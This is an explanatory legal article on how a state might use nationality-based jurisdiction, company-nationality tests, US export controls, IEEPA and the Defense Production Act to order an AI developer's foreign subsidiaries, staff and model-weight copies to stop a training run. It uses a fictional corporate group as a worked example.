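# Nationality-based jurisdiction over AI developers' foreign subsidiaries, staff and assets

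## How a state claims authority over people and firms abroad

Nationality-based jurisdiction is the authority a state claims over people and companies because they are its nationals, wherever they are. Most states use it to punish at least some crimes their citizens commit abroad, and some use it to regulate what their companies do in other countries. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the companies that build the most capable models work in several countries, so part of the work a government wants to stop or direct may be outside its borders.

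Suppose a government learns that a company it regards as its own is behind a dangerous training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) in a data centre abroad. The government's police cannot enter the data centre, but the company has its head office at home, and some of the engineers abroad are the government's own citizens. What the government can order, and what it can do if its orders are refused, differ for the parent company, its foreign subsidiaries, its staff and the model itself.

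Governments once claimed authority over people and firms abroad only in fairly exceptional cases. In *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, attributed the growth in such claims partly to the movement of people across borders and partly to the rising number of multinational corporations.

### Making law, applying it and enforcing it

Lawyers use the word "jurisdiction" for three separate powers, and treating them as one causes much confusion. The definitions here come from the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States (2018), a summary of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practitioners. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) sets out these definitions.

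Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make law for given people, property or conduct. A parliament exercises this authority when it makes it a crime for citizens to bribe officials in other countries.

Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to a person or thing, mainly through courts. In 2015 an appeal court in The Hague agreed to hear a case against Shell and its Nigerian subsidiary over oil spills in Nigeria. When it ruled on Shell's liability in 2021, the court applied Nigerian rather than Dutch law.

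Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel people to comply with the law. Police officers exercise it when they arrest a suspect or seize a server.

Each power has its own limits. Under the US constitution, an American court may hear claims against a foreign company that arose outside the United States only if the company is "essentially at home" in the country. In the U.S. Supreme Court's 2014 case *Daimler AG v. Bauman*, the plaintiffs argued that a California court had jurisdiction over a German parent company because the group's US importer and distributor had offices in the state. The lower court had agreed, reasoning that the subsidiary's services were so important that the parent would otherwise have had to perform them itself. The Supreme Court found this test far too broad, since, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Multinational Enterprises and the Reach of U.S. Courts* points out,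 nearly every parent and subsidiary would meet it. Jurisdiction over one company in a group therefore does not automatically extend to the others.

A state may generally enforce its law only within its own borders, a limit classically stated in the *Lotus* case. In August 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch after the Lotus reached Constantinople. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that Turkey had broken no rule of international law by prosecuting him. The court allowed states "a wide measure of discretion" in applying their law to acts abroad, but held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it.

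Turkey was able to try the officer because his ship had sailed into a Turkish port. If the Lotus had returned to France instead, Turkish law could still have applied to him, but Turkish police could not have arrested him there.

A state can lawfully forbid an act abroad and still be unable to stop it there. The United States could make it an offence for an American engineer in London to keep working on a training run, but US agents could not arrest the engineer or shut down the machines there without British consent. Britain might well refuse to extradite someone for conduct that is not a crime in Britain. Until it agreed, the US government could act only at home, by targeting the engineer's American bank account, arresting the engineer on the next visit to the United States, or putting pressure on an employer with an office in California.

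### The links that justify a rule

The *Lotus* judges were more generous to lawmakers than states have since been to one another. In practice, according to Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, governments look for a positive ground before they legislate for conduct abroad. Section 407 of the Restatement (Fourth) puts this as a requirement of a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it wants to regulate. Four connections could matter for AI work abroad. (A further ground, universality, needs no connection at all, but it covers only crimes such as piracy and genocide.)

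Territory is the most secure basis for jurisdiction. Under section 408, reprinted on H2O's online casebook page for *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, a state may make law for the persons, property and conduct within its borders. For a training run abroad, this favours the host state, where the subsidiary, employee or asset is located. The home state, which claims the company or person as its national, may still find a territorial link. US courts have found one in emails that passed through an American server and in payments that cleared through an American bank. Ryngaert considers such thin links problematic because people cannot foresee which country's law will apply to them. Other governments, however, have hardly protested.

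The effects principle covers conduct abroad that has "a substantial effect" inside the state, in the words of section 409. It is usually applied in competition law, for example when a country prosecutes a foreign cartel for raising the prices its consumers pay. It fits a training run less well, because the government wants to act before the harm, when there may be no effect yet. The older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987) also included conduct "intended to have" a substantial effect, but a developer that causes an accident will not have intended one.

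A government might do better with the protective principle, which lets a state make law against foreign acts that threaten its security or the working of its government, even if nothing has yet happened on its territory. Espionage and counterfeiting are the standard examples. International law does not limit the kinds of threat a state may name, and most observers accept the principle for security regulations as well as for crimes. A government could plausibly use it to cover a dangerous training run, but other governments can interpret the principle just as broadly. China's 2020 national security law for Hong Kong covers offences committed outside the territory by people who are not its permanent residents. When critics objected, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that other states rely on the same principle.

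Under the nationality principle, also called active personality, a state may make law for its own nationals wherever they are, even if their conduct neither endangers the state nor has effects at home. According to section 410 of the American Restatement (Fourth), international law recognizes a state's jurisdiction to prescribe law for "the conduct, interests, status, and relations of its nationals outside its territory". The same casebook prints this section with the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Walczak* (1986).

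Section 410 describes a permission that binds no one until a state uses it. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. But if Congress has clearly reached further than international law allows, and the statute cannot be read any other way, American courts will apply it anyway. Effective resistance to such overreach is therefore more likely to come from foreign governments and courts than from American courts.

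The four principles also have no order of priority. The American engineer in London is subject to US law by nationality and British law by territory, and both claims are valid. Under section 403 of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, states whose laws conflicted should each weigh their own interest against the other's, considering factors such as the importance of the rule and people's justified expectations, and give way if the other's interest was clearly greater. The Restatement (Fourth) no longer treats this as a duty under international law, because too few states act as if they are bound by it, but keeps reasonableness as a way of interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert accepts this view of state practice but thinks that some duty of restraint still follows from general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality. His argument is respectable,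 but it offers little protection to an engineer who receives contradictory orders from two states.

### Why nationality is simple for people and difficult for companies

The nationality principle is largely uncontested when applied to people. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a guide for judges, reduces the test to the nationality of the person who acted. That is usually easy to establish, although some people have two nationalities.

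The nationality principle is accepted, but the reasons for it are disputed. The traditional reason is that some states do not extradite their own nationals, who could otherwise commit a crime abroad, go home and escape trial. The main reason today appears to be allegiance: a state protects its citizens abroad, so they owe its laws some respect. Critics answer that a crime in a distant country need not disturb public order at home. Ryngaert finds it more persuasive that someone who offends abroad may do so again after coming home, and that the host state may expect the home state to take some responsibility for its own people. Many states confine the principle to serious offences, or to acts that are also crimes where they take place, but there is no indication that international law requires this. The principle is unpopular in some areas even when applied to individuals. Few countries tax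 citizens who live abroad, and the United States, which does, is widely thought to have no good justification for it.

Companies have nationalities too, and states often use them as a basis for regulating conduct abroad. A 2017 French law, for example, requires large companies to watch for human rights and environmental harm in their operations and supply chains abroad. Laws like this can force major changes in other countries, yet they have met little protest. They apply to the legislating state's own companies, and host states mostly share their aims.

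A corporate group is legally a collection of companies, each of which may have a different nationality. Other states begin to protest when a state treats a foreign company as its national because that state's own nationals control the company. The United States does this in its sanctions on Cuba, which extend to the foreign subsidiaries of American parent companies. The European Community objected to American claims over foreign companies in 1982, but the United States has not abandoned the practice.

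Home and host states each have a real argument over whether a ban should bind a company's foreign subsidiaries. If it binds only the parent, the parent can move the forbidden work into a foreign subsidiary, and the home state will have regulated very little. But the host state regards the subsidiary as its own national. The subsidiary exists under the host state's law, employs people on its territory and pays its taxes, and the ban would make it obey a foreign government because of who owns its shares. The Restatement (Third) covers foreign branches and subsidiaries in a separate section, section 414, which *Jurisdiction with Respect to Foreign Branches and Subsidiaries* (Marcuss, 1992) examines.

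### How a large AI developer is built

The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a corporate group. In the Anthropic group, which develops the Claude models, it is a Delaware corporation with its offices in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public share offering, states that a trust elects the majority of the board and that a company of the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The offering raised $81 billion in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Public investors can therefore own much of the company without controlling it.

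An American official can easily classify Anthropic as a US company because it has a Delaware charter and a California head office. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, is harder to classify. *Corporate National Identity*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes it as a Cayman Islands company in which global institutions own most of the equity and a Chinese founder holds voting control. Its nationality depends on whether the test is place of incorporation, ownership or control.

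A corporate group can work abroad through a branch or a subsidiary. A branch is an office of the same company. If a Delaware company opens a branch in London, the Delaware company signs the leases, employs the staff and owes the debts. An order to the company covers the branch without any further legal step, although British law also applies to the branch. A subsidiary is a separate company, with its own legal personality, that the parent owns or controls. It has its own directors, who owe their duties under the law of the country where it was founded. The parent can vote its shares and replace those directors, but an order addressed to the parent does not by itself name the subsidiary.

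Staff may also differ in nationality from the company they work for. An American company may employ Indian and Chinese researchers in San Francisco, and its British subsidiary may employ Americans. An employee of one company in the group may take daily instructions from a manager at another.

The last item is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run or modify the model. Because weights are files, a developer can keep identical copies in several countries. The owner of a copy, the data centre operator and the engineers with the passwords may all have different nationalities.

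### The example group and the example order

A fictional developer, "the example group", makes it possible to try each rule on the same facts. It consists of the following parts:

- The parent is a Delaware company with 1,000 staff in the United States. Of these, 350 are foreign nationals, which in US export control means people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, and who do not have protected status as refugees or asylees.
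- The parent owns all of a UK subsidiary with 200 staff, 60 of them US citizens or permanent residents. The subsidiary keeps a copy of the weights in Norway.
- The parent owns 45% of a venture in Singapore and appoints three of its five directors. It has a minority of the shares and a majority of the board, so a rule about ownership and a rule about control can give different results.

The US government then issues the group an emergency order ("the example order") to stop a training run, give the run no technical help, and lock every copy of the weights. The order is also fictional, though the government sent Anthropic a real directive in June 2026.

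These demands fall on different people. Only someone who controls the computers can stop the run. The ban on help applies to every researcher who might answer a colleague's question, whichever company employs them. Locking the weights takes someone with access to each copy. For the copy in Norway, the obvious candidate is the UK subsidiary, so a British company would face a US order about a file in a third country.

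## How the nationality of a company is decided

Companies have no proof of nationality that every state accepts, whereas a person can usually rely on a passport. Officials look at which country's law the company is registered under, where its managers run it from, who owns its shares, or who controls its decisions. A company can be British on one of these tests and American on another, so a government can choose the test that gives it jurisdiction.

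### Four tests

The incorporation test gives a company the nationality of the state under whose law it was formed. Applying it requires only an entry in a company register, which anyone can look up. International courts start from this test, and US regulations use it to count companies organized under US law as "US persons". Founders choose a company's nationality when they choose where to register it, and they can often change the nationality of the group's parent company later by placing a new holding company in another country at the top. Under this test ByteDance is a Cayman Islands company, although few US officials would treat it as one.

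Under the real seat test, a company's nationality depends on where it is actually run, judged by where its directors meet and its senior managers work. Several continental European countries have traditionally used the test in their company law, and US controls on AI chips use a version of it based on the location of a company's headquarters. Paperwork alone is less likely to change a company's nationality under this test, but a company can move its managers, as the Chinese-founded AI company Manus did when it relocated to Singapore in 2025. If the executives are spread over three cities, there may be no clear answer.

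Under the ownership test, an official adds up the shares that a state's nationals hold and compares the total with a threshold, often 50%. The official needs a full list of shareholders, including people who hold shares through intermediaries. The US Treasury uses a 50% threshold to extend sanctions from a listed person to the companies that person owns. Owners can change the result by selling just enough shares to fall below the threshold.

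Under the control test, a company's nationality depends on who can decide what it does. That power can come from votes, rights to appoint directors, or contracts that give someone a veto. The American sanctions on Cuba use this test alongside ownership. Control can differ from ownership, as it does at Anthropic because of the founders' votes. A shareholder can also give up board seats while keeping all its shares, and outsiders may not notice the change.

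### Barcelona Traction

The leading judgment on company nationality is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970), which concerned an electricity business in Catalonia. Its founders set up the holding company, Barcelona Traction, in Toronto in 1911. The holding company's subsidiaries, three Canadian and the rest Spanish, supplied most of Catalonia's electricity when the Spanish Civil War began in 1936. Belgium claimed that Belgian investors owned 88% of the holding company's shares.

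Barcelona Traction stopped paying interest on its bonds during the civil war. The Spanish authorities later refused to authorize the foreign currency it needed to resume payments on its sterling bonds. In February 1948 three Spaniards who had recently bought some of these bonds asked a court in Reus to declare the company bankrupt, and the court did so three days later. Trustees then had the subsidiaries' shares, which were outside Spain, cancelled and replaced with new ones. In 1952 they sold the new shares to a newly formed Spanish company, which took over the whole business.

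The trustees also obtained decisions that moved the head offices of two of the Canadian subsidiaries from Toronto to Barcelona. Belgium objected that this purported to turn Canadian companies into Spanish ones, which the law governing them did not allow. Host states can therefore try to change a subsidiary's nationality too, and they have the advantage of having the business on their territory.

Canada protested to Spain for several years on behalf of the company Barcelona Traction and then stopped. Belgium brought a case against Spain on behalf of the company's Belgian shareholders. This was a claim of diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up an injury to its national as its own claim against another state. The court rejected it by fifteen votes to one. The judges held that the traditional rule gives the right of protection to the state under whose law the company was incorporated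 and where it has its registered office. They noted that Barcelona Traction had kept its accounts and share registers in Canada for more than fifty years and had held board meetings there for many of those years. When a state wrongs a company, the general rule authorizes "the national State of the company alone to make a claim". Here that was Canada, even though it had chosen not to pursue the matter.

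The judges relied mainly on the separation between a company and its shareholders. Shareholders have some rights of their own, such as voting at general meetings and receiving declared dividends, and Belgium could have complained if Spain had violated those. But Belgium did not base its case on them, and a fall in the value of the shares was not enough. The court also had the practical concern that if the shareholders' state could claim, the owner of 1% would have as good a case for protection as the owner of 90%. Shares in international companies change hands often, so several governments might bring competing claims over the same injury.

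Even the ownership of the shares was disputed. Large blocks had been held in the names of American nominees, to protect the shares if Belgium was invaded during the Second World War. Belgium regarded its own investors as the real owners throughout, while Spain argued that the nominees were the true shareholders. A regulator who relies on ownership may have to settle questions like this before giving an order.

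Willem Riphagen, the judge Belgium had chosen for the case, cast the only vote against. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Riphagen* (1970), he objected that the majority had derived the rights of states from private company law, which exists for other purposes. In his view, a business activity abroad can be linked to a state through that state's nationals, territory or government, and a court should look at the activity as a whole.

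The judgment settled which state may complain when another state mistreats a company. Lawyers still disagree about whether it also settled which state may regulate the company. The European Community cited it in its 1982 objection to American claims, and in the same year a Dutch court refused, in the Sensor case, to treat a Dutch subsidiary as American because of its American owner. There is a good argument that the judgment settled both questions, because a company is usually thought to owe obedience to the state that may protect it. If the United States cannot complain on behalf of a British subsidiary that a third country has mistreated, it is hard to see why it should be able to give that subsidiary orders.

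The judgment itself, however, supports a narrower reading. The International Court of Justice stated its rule for "purposes of diplomatic protection" and added that even in that field no absolute test of a "genuine connection" had found general acceptance. Its worry about competing claims also applies poorly to regulation, since international law already accepts that two states may regulate the same person. The judges also acknowledged that states sometimes look behind a company's legal form. During the world wars, governments applied enemy-property laws to companies under enemy influence, including some that were legally the governments' own nationals.

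The narrower reading seems right. The judgment does not forbid a state to regulate foreign companies that its nationals own or control. But it does not support the state's claim to do so either, and the country of incorporation starts with the stronger claim.

### How US chip controls came to use headquarters

The incorporation test works badly for a government that wants to keep goods away from a foreign rival. A Chinese technology company can register a subsidiary in Malaysia, and under this test the subsidiary is Malaysian. The United States ran into this problem with AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports with both civilian and military uses, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022.

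A year later BIS expanded the controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that had its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent had its headquarters, in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5", wherever the company receiving the chips was located. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The licence requirement therefore applied to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, even if the subsidiary was registered there.

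In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips, and BIS moved the headquarters provision for those chips into it. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. This gave exporters reason to doubt whether the older headquarters requirement still applied.

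BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It said the headquarters requirement still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule, and the promise not to enforce covered only chips for other companies. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* gives a Malaysian subsidiary of China's Tencent as an example of an affected buyer. It also relays a claim that Chinese-owned companies had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips through the loophole.

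A company that was not allowed to buy American chips could still rent them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on American chips in another company's data centre abroad, and that company needed no licence to rent it the chips.

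A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this option. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents it as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The rule still operates by controlling the supply of chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The same applies if only a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there.

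"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, which is a small number for a company training frontier models. The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so operators cannot easily avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites. The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

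A separate part of the rule uses headquarters to grant an advantage. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Users with a US headquarters, or a US-headquartered ultimate parent, are exempt as long as the supplier reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. (The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.)

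The "ultimate parent" wording lets BIS ignore any number of subsidiaries in between, but the official or exporter still has to find out which company is at the top and where its headquarters are. This is easy for a listed company with one main office, but harder for a joint venture without a majority owner or a founder-controlled group that has recently moved its executives abroad.

### Counting shares down a chain

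BIS has also tried an ownership test. It keeps lists, the best known being the Entity List, of foreign companies that need a licence to receive some or all American goods. These restrictions used not to apply to a listed company's subsidiary if it was a separate company and was not listed itself. In September 2025 BIS published the "Affiliates Rule", which extended them to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. The rule let ownership override separate legal personality, much as an ownership test of nationality would, although it did not give companies a nationality.

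BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension by two months, until 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects this extension with the truce. The ownership test has therefore become a subject of trade negotiations, and exporters cannot be sure that it will stay suspended after that date.

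Any 50% rule needs a method for counting indirect ownership. Suppose a listed company owns 60% of company B, and B owns 60% of company C. Multiplying the stakes gives the listed company's economic share of C:

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, or 36%

By this calculation, the rule does not cover C. But an official can also assess ownership link by link. The listed company owns more than half of B, so B's entire 60% stake in C counts as the listed company's, and the rule covers C. The US Treasury uses this method for its sanctions, which were the model for the Affiliates Rule. The gap between the two methods widens as the chain gets longer. After four links of 51% each, the top company has an economic share of less than 7% in the bottom one, but the link-by-link method still treats the top company as the owner.

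Counting link by link is not always stricter. Suppose the listed company owns 45% of B, B owns 60% of C, and the listed company also holds 25% of C directly. Multiplication gives:

(0.45 × 0.60) + 0.25 = 0.52, or 52%

This puts C over the threshold. If each link is assessed separately, B's stake in C does not count, because the listed company owns less than half of B. Only the direct 25% remains, so C falls below the threshold. A company that knows which method applies can arrange its shareholdings accordingly.

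### Denying goods is easier than giving orders

These chip rules use a foreign company's nationality to deny it goods, which is much easier than using a home company's nationality to command its subsidiaries abroad. BIS regulates the supplier, which wants to keep buying and selling American technology. The Chinese-owned company does not have to do anything, so it does not matter whether it accepts American authority. The host government may dislike the rule, but the United States does not need its help to withhold a licence. If a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department can respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements, according to Stan, and it can impose both from Washington.

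An order to a home company's foreign subsidiary requires people in another country to act, perhaps against that country's law. It also changes the company's incentive to prove its nationality. A developer that wants chips in Singapore has good reason to prove that it is American, but it might argue that it is not when an American order threatens its British business.

Denial is a poor way to stop a training run that has already begun, because chips already in a data centre keep working. In its May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security told legitimate data centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using chips they already had. To stop a run within days, a government needs someone who will obey its order to do so.

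### The tests applied to the example group

The table gives different results for the UK subsidiary and the Singapore venture, assuming each is registered and managed in the country where it operates.

| Test | UK subsidiary | Singapore venture |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | British | Singaporean |
| Headquarters | British by its own; American by its ultimate parent's | Singaporean by its own; unclear by an ultimate parent's |
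| Ownership of 50% or more | American (100%) | Not American (45%) |
| Control | American | American (three of five directors) |

The US government can claim the UK subsidiary through its owner, its controller or its ultimate parent's headquarters. Britain can claim it because it is incorporated and headquartered there, which is the stronger position under *Barcelona Traction*. The American claim to the Singapore venture depends almost entirely on the Delaware parent's board majority, which the parent would lose if it gave up one of its three seats, even if it kept all its shares. If it bought another 5% of the shares, the venture would also meet a 50% ownership test. At the parent's current stake, the example order would cover the venture if it applied to controlled companies, but not if it applied only to majority-owned ones.

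## What US emergency and export laws say about persons abroad

An American president cannot stop a training run on the strength of the nationality principle alone. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck down the order because neither a statute nor the constitution gave him that power. A lawyer drafting the example order would therefore look for a statute, most likely one of these:

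- the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions
- the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put defence orders ahead of a company's other work
- the Export Control Reform Act, the basis of the EAR

### How courts decide whether a statute applies abroad

The exact wording of each statute matters because courts presume that Congress legislates only for US territory. The Supreme Court gave this presumption its present form in three cases.

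In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought an Australian bank's shares on an Australian exchange sued under US securities law, because the alleged fraud began at the bank's mortgage subsidiary in Florida. Lower courts had for decades accepted such cases if enough of the conduct or its effects occurred in the United States. The Supreme Court rejected that approach: "When a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none." The provision they sued under regulated purchases and sales of securities, and these had taken place in Australia, so the alleged deception in Florida was not enough for it to apply.

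*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out a two-step test for whether a US law applies to a case involving events abroad. A court first looks for a clear sign that Congress meant the provision to apply abroad. If it finds none, it identifies the provision's "focus", the conduct or interest the provision deals with, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. Courts apply the test to each provision separately. In *RJR Nabisco*, the law's ban on racketeering covered some conduct abroad, but its right to sue for damages did not cover injuries suffered there.

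*Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) shows how clearly a statute must indicate that it applies abroad. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, had won about $96 million from European companies that used its trademarks, mostly on sales outside the United States. The trademark statute covered "all commerce which may lawfully be regulated by Congress", but the Supreme Court found even this broad wording too general to overcome the presumption against applying US law abroad. It held that the infringing use itself had to be in the United States.

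The presumption also applies when the person abroad is a US citizen. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), an American working in Saudi Arabia accused his American employer of discrimination, and the Supreme Court held that the civil rights law did not cover work abroad. Congress amended the law later that year to protect citizens who work abroad for American companies or foreign companies they control.

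Citizenship matters more once Congress has clearly applied a statute to citizens abroad. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines under such a statute against an American in Paris who had ignored subpoenas to testify in the United States. An older exception to the need for clear language covers crimes against the government itself. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), the court inferred that Congress meant a law against defrauding the government to cover citizens overseas, although the law did not mention them. A prosecutor could cite *Bowman* to support a security order, but relying on it would be risky where the statute does not say whether it applies abroad.

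### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The president can use the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA) only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The source of the threat must be "in whole or substantial part outside the United States" (U.S. Code, section 1701). Courts rarely question such declarations. Even so, a dangerous training run by an American company in California would not easily meet this requirement, and the president would have to point to something foreign, such as a rival government trying to steal the model. A run at a British subsidiary would meet it much more easily.

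The older text of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) published by Justia lets the president "investigate, regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" dealings in property, including its use, transfer and holding. The later text published by OFAC, the Treasury office that runs most sanctions programmes, adds a power to block property during an investigation. The president can also demand records and information under oath. IEEPA can therefore support orders to act as well as bans, subject to one condition about the property and another about jurisdiction.

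IEEPA's powers over property apply only if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in the property. Treasury regulations define this broadly to include indirect interests. The UK subsidiary's copy of the weights qualifies easily, since a British company holds it. A copy that the Delaware parent owns outright and keeps on its own servers in California may not qualify. Even if the parent has foreign shareholders, they do not normally own its assets. The government might look for a foreign licensee or lender with rights in the model. The condition is therefore easier to meet for a copy abroad than for one in the United States.

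Either the person who acts or the property concerned must be "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". This covers an American engineer in London, even when dealing with British property, and a British company's account at a New York bank. The Norwegian copy of the weights is outside the United States, so the US government would need jurisdiction over a person who controls it.

Congress took the phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" from the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 and did not define it in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The phrase clearly covers citizens and companies organized under US law, but it is less clear whether it covers their foreign subsidiaries. Most sanctions regulations issued under IEEPA apply to "US persons", which usually excludes such subsidiaries. The Iran rules are the main exception; the Cuba rules also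 cover foreign subsidiaries, but they rest on the 1917 act. If a president tried to include foreign subsidiaries in an AI order, a subsidiary could cite *Abitron* and argue that a general reference to US jurisdiction does not clearly show that Congress meant to regulate foreign companies. The government would reply that the whole statute concerns foreign threats and foreign property. That reply is convincing for Americans abroad but less so for a British company, because the phrase does not settle who is subject to US jurisdiction.

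A person who wilfully breaks an IEEPA order faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, before adjustments for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is more. Causing someone else's violation is also an offence, which puts foreign companies that deal with American banks or suppliers at risk.

### What the tariff ruling changed

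In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from most countries. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the statute's power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Six justices agreed on that result. Three of them also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic or political importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

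The ruling weakens the example order less than one might expect, because the government had tried to derive a power to tax from the word "regulate", whereas "prohibit" and "compel" are already in the statute. The dissenters' complaint also helps the government here. As quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, they pointed out that nobody disputed the president's power under IEEPA to impose quotas or "even total embargoes".

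More inventive uses of IEEPA are now riskier. If a president relied on the word "regulate" to set up a permanent licensing system for large training runs, with safety tests and fees, a court could object that Congress had never mentioned such a system and that it would affect a very large industry. An order freezing one model during a declared emergency is much closer to how presidents have used the statute before.

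### The exemption for information

Section 1702(b) of the U.S. Code bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that do not transfer anything of value. Another exemption in the section, which Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994, protects the import and export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and compact discs.

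In 2020 the first Trump administration used IEEPA to try to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions because IEEPA exempts informational materials, and people used the app to exchange videos and other such material across borders.

Whether model weights are informational material is unsettled. A developer could argue that weights are files of numbers, that companies publish such files every week, and that Congress made the format irrelevant. The government could answer that people do not read weights, and that weights work more like a machine than a film. It could also cite Treasury sanctions regulations, some of which exclude software subject to the EAR and material unfinished at the time of the deal, such as a model still in training.

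The statute's exemption does not cover exports subject to national security controls under the Export Administration Act. Congress repealed most of that Act in 2018, and lawyers could argue over whether the exemption now excludes exports controlled under its replacement, the Export Control Reform Act.

The government has the better argument on closed weights, which the developer keeps secret while selling only access to the model. Its argument is weaker for technical help, because a researcher's explanation to a colleague in London looks very much like information, or even personal communication. An order to stop a training run is the least open to legal challenge, since running a computer does not in itself import or export anything.

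### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I of the act does not require a declared emergency. The president only has to consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must make additional findings, including that the material is scarce and essential to defence.

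The president's main tool under the Defense Production Act is the "rated order", a purchase order that a supplier must put ahead of its other work. The government still uses it widely. The president invoked the act in October 2026 over energy shortfalls, according to Jeyaretnam (2026) in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*. In December the Interior Department issued its own rule for rated energy orders. Recipients must accept these orders, with some exceptions, and wilful violations are a crime, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). The maximum penalty is a year in prison, a $10,000 fine or both, which is milder than under IEEPA.

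A rated order can make a company do something sooner, but it is of little use for making a company stop. The power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" is more promising because, under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation directive can require a company to stop producing an item or stop using particular facilities. The government could try to treat a data centre as a facility and redirect its computing power to defence work, which would also end the training run. No president has used the act in this way, and a court might see the defence work as a pretext.

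The Defense Production Act is better suited to finding out what a developer is doing. It lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. In October 2023, President Biden used it to order reports on the largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The act no longer allows the government to take property, because Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

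Title I does not clearly extend to companies or citizens abroad. It refers to "any person" capable of filling an order, but under *Morrison* that wording is not enough to apply it abroad. Title I also excludes employment contracts, so the government could not use a rated order to direct an individual engineer's work. To get priority from foreign suppliers, the Pentagon relies on non-binding arrangements with allied governments, including Britain and Norway.

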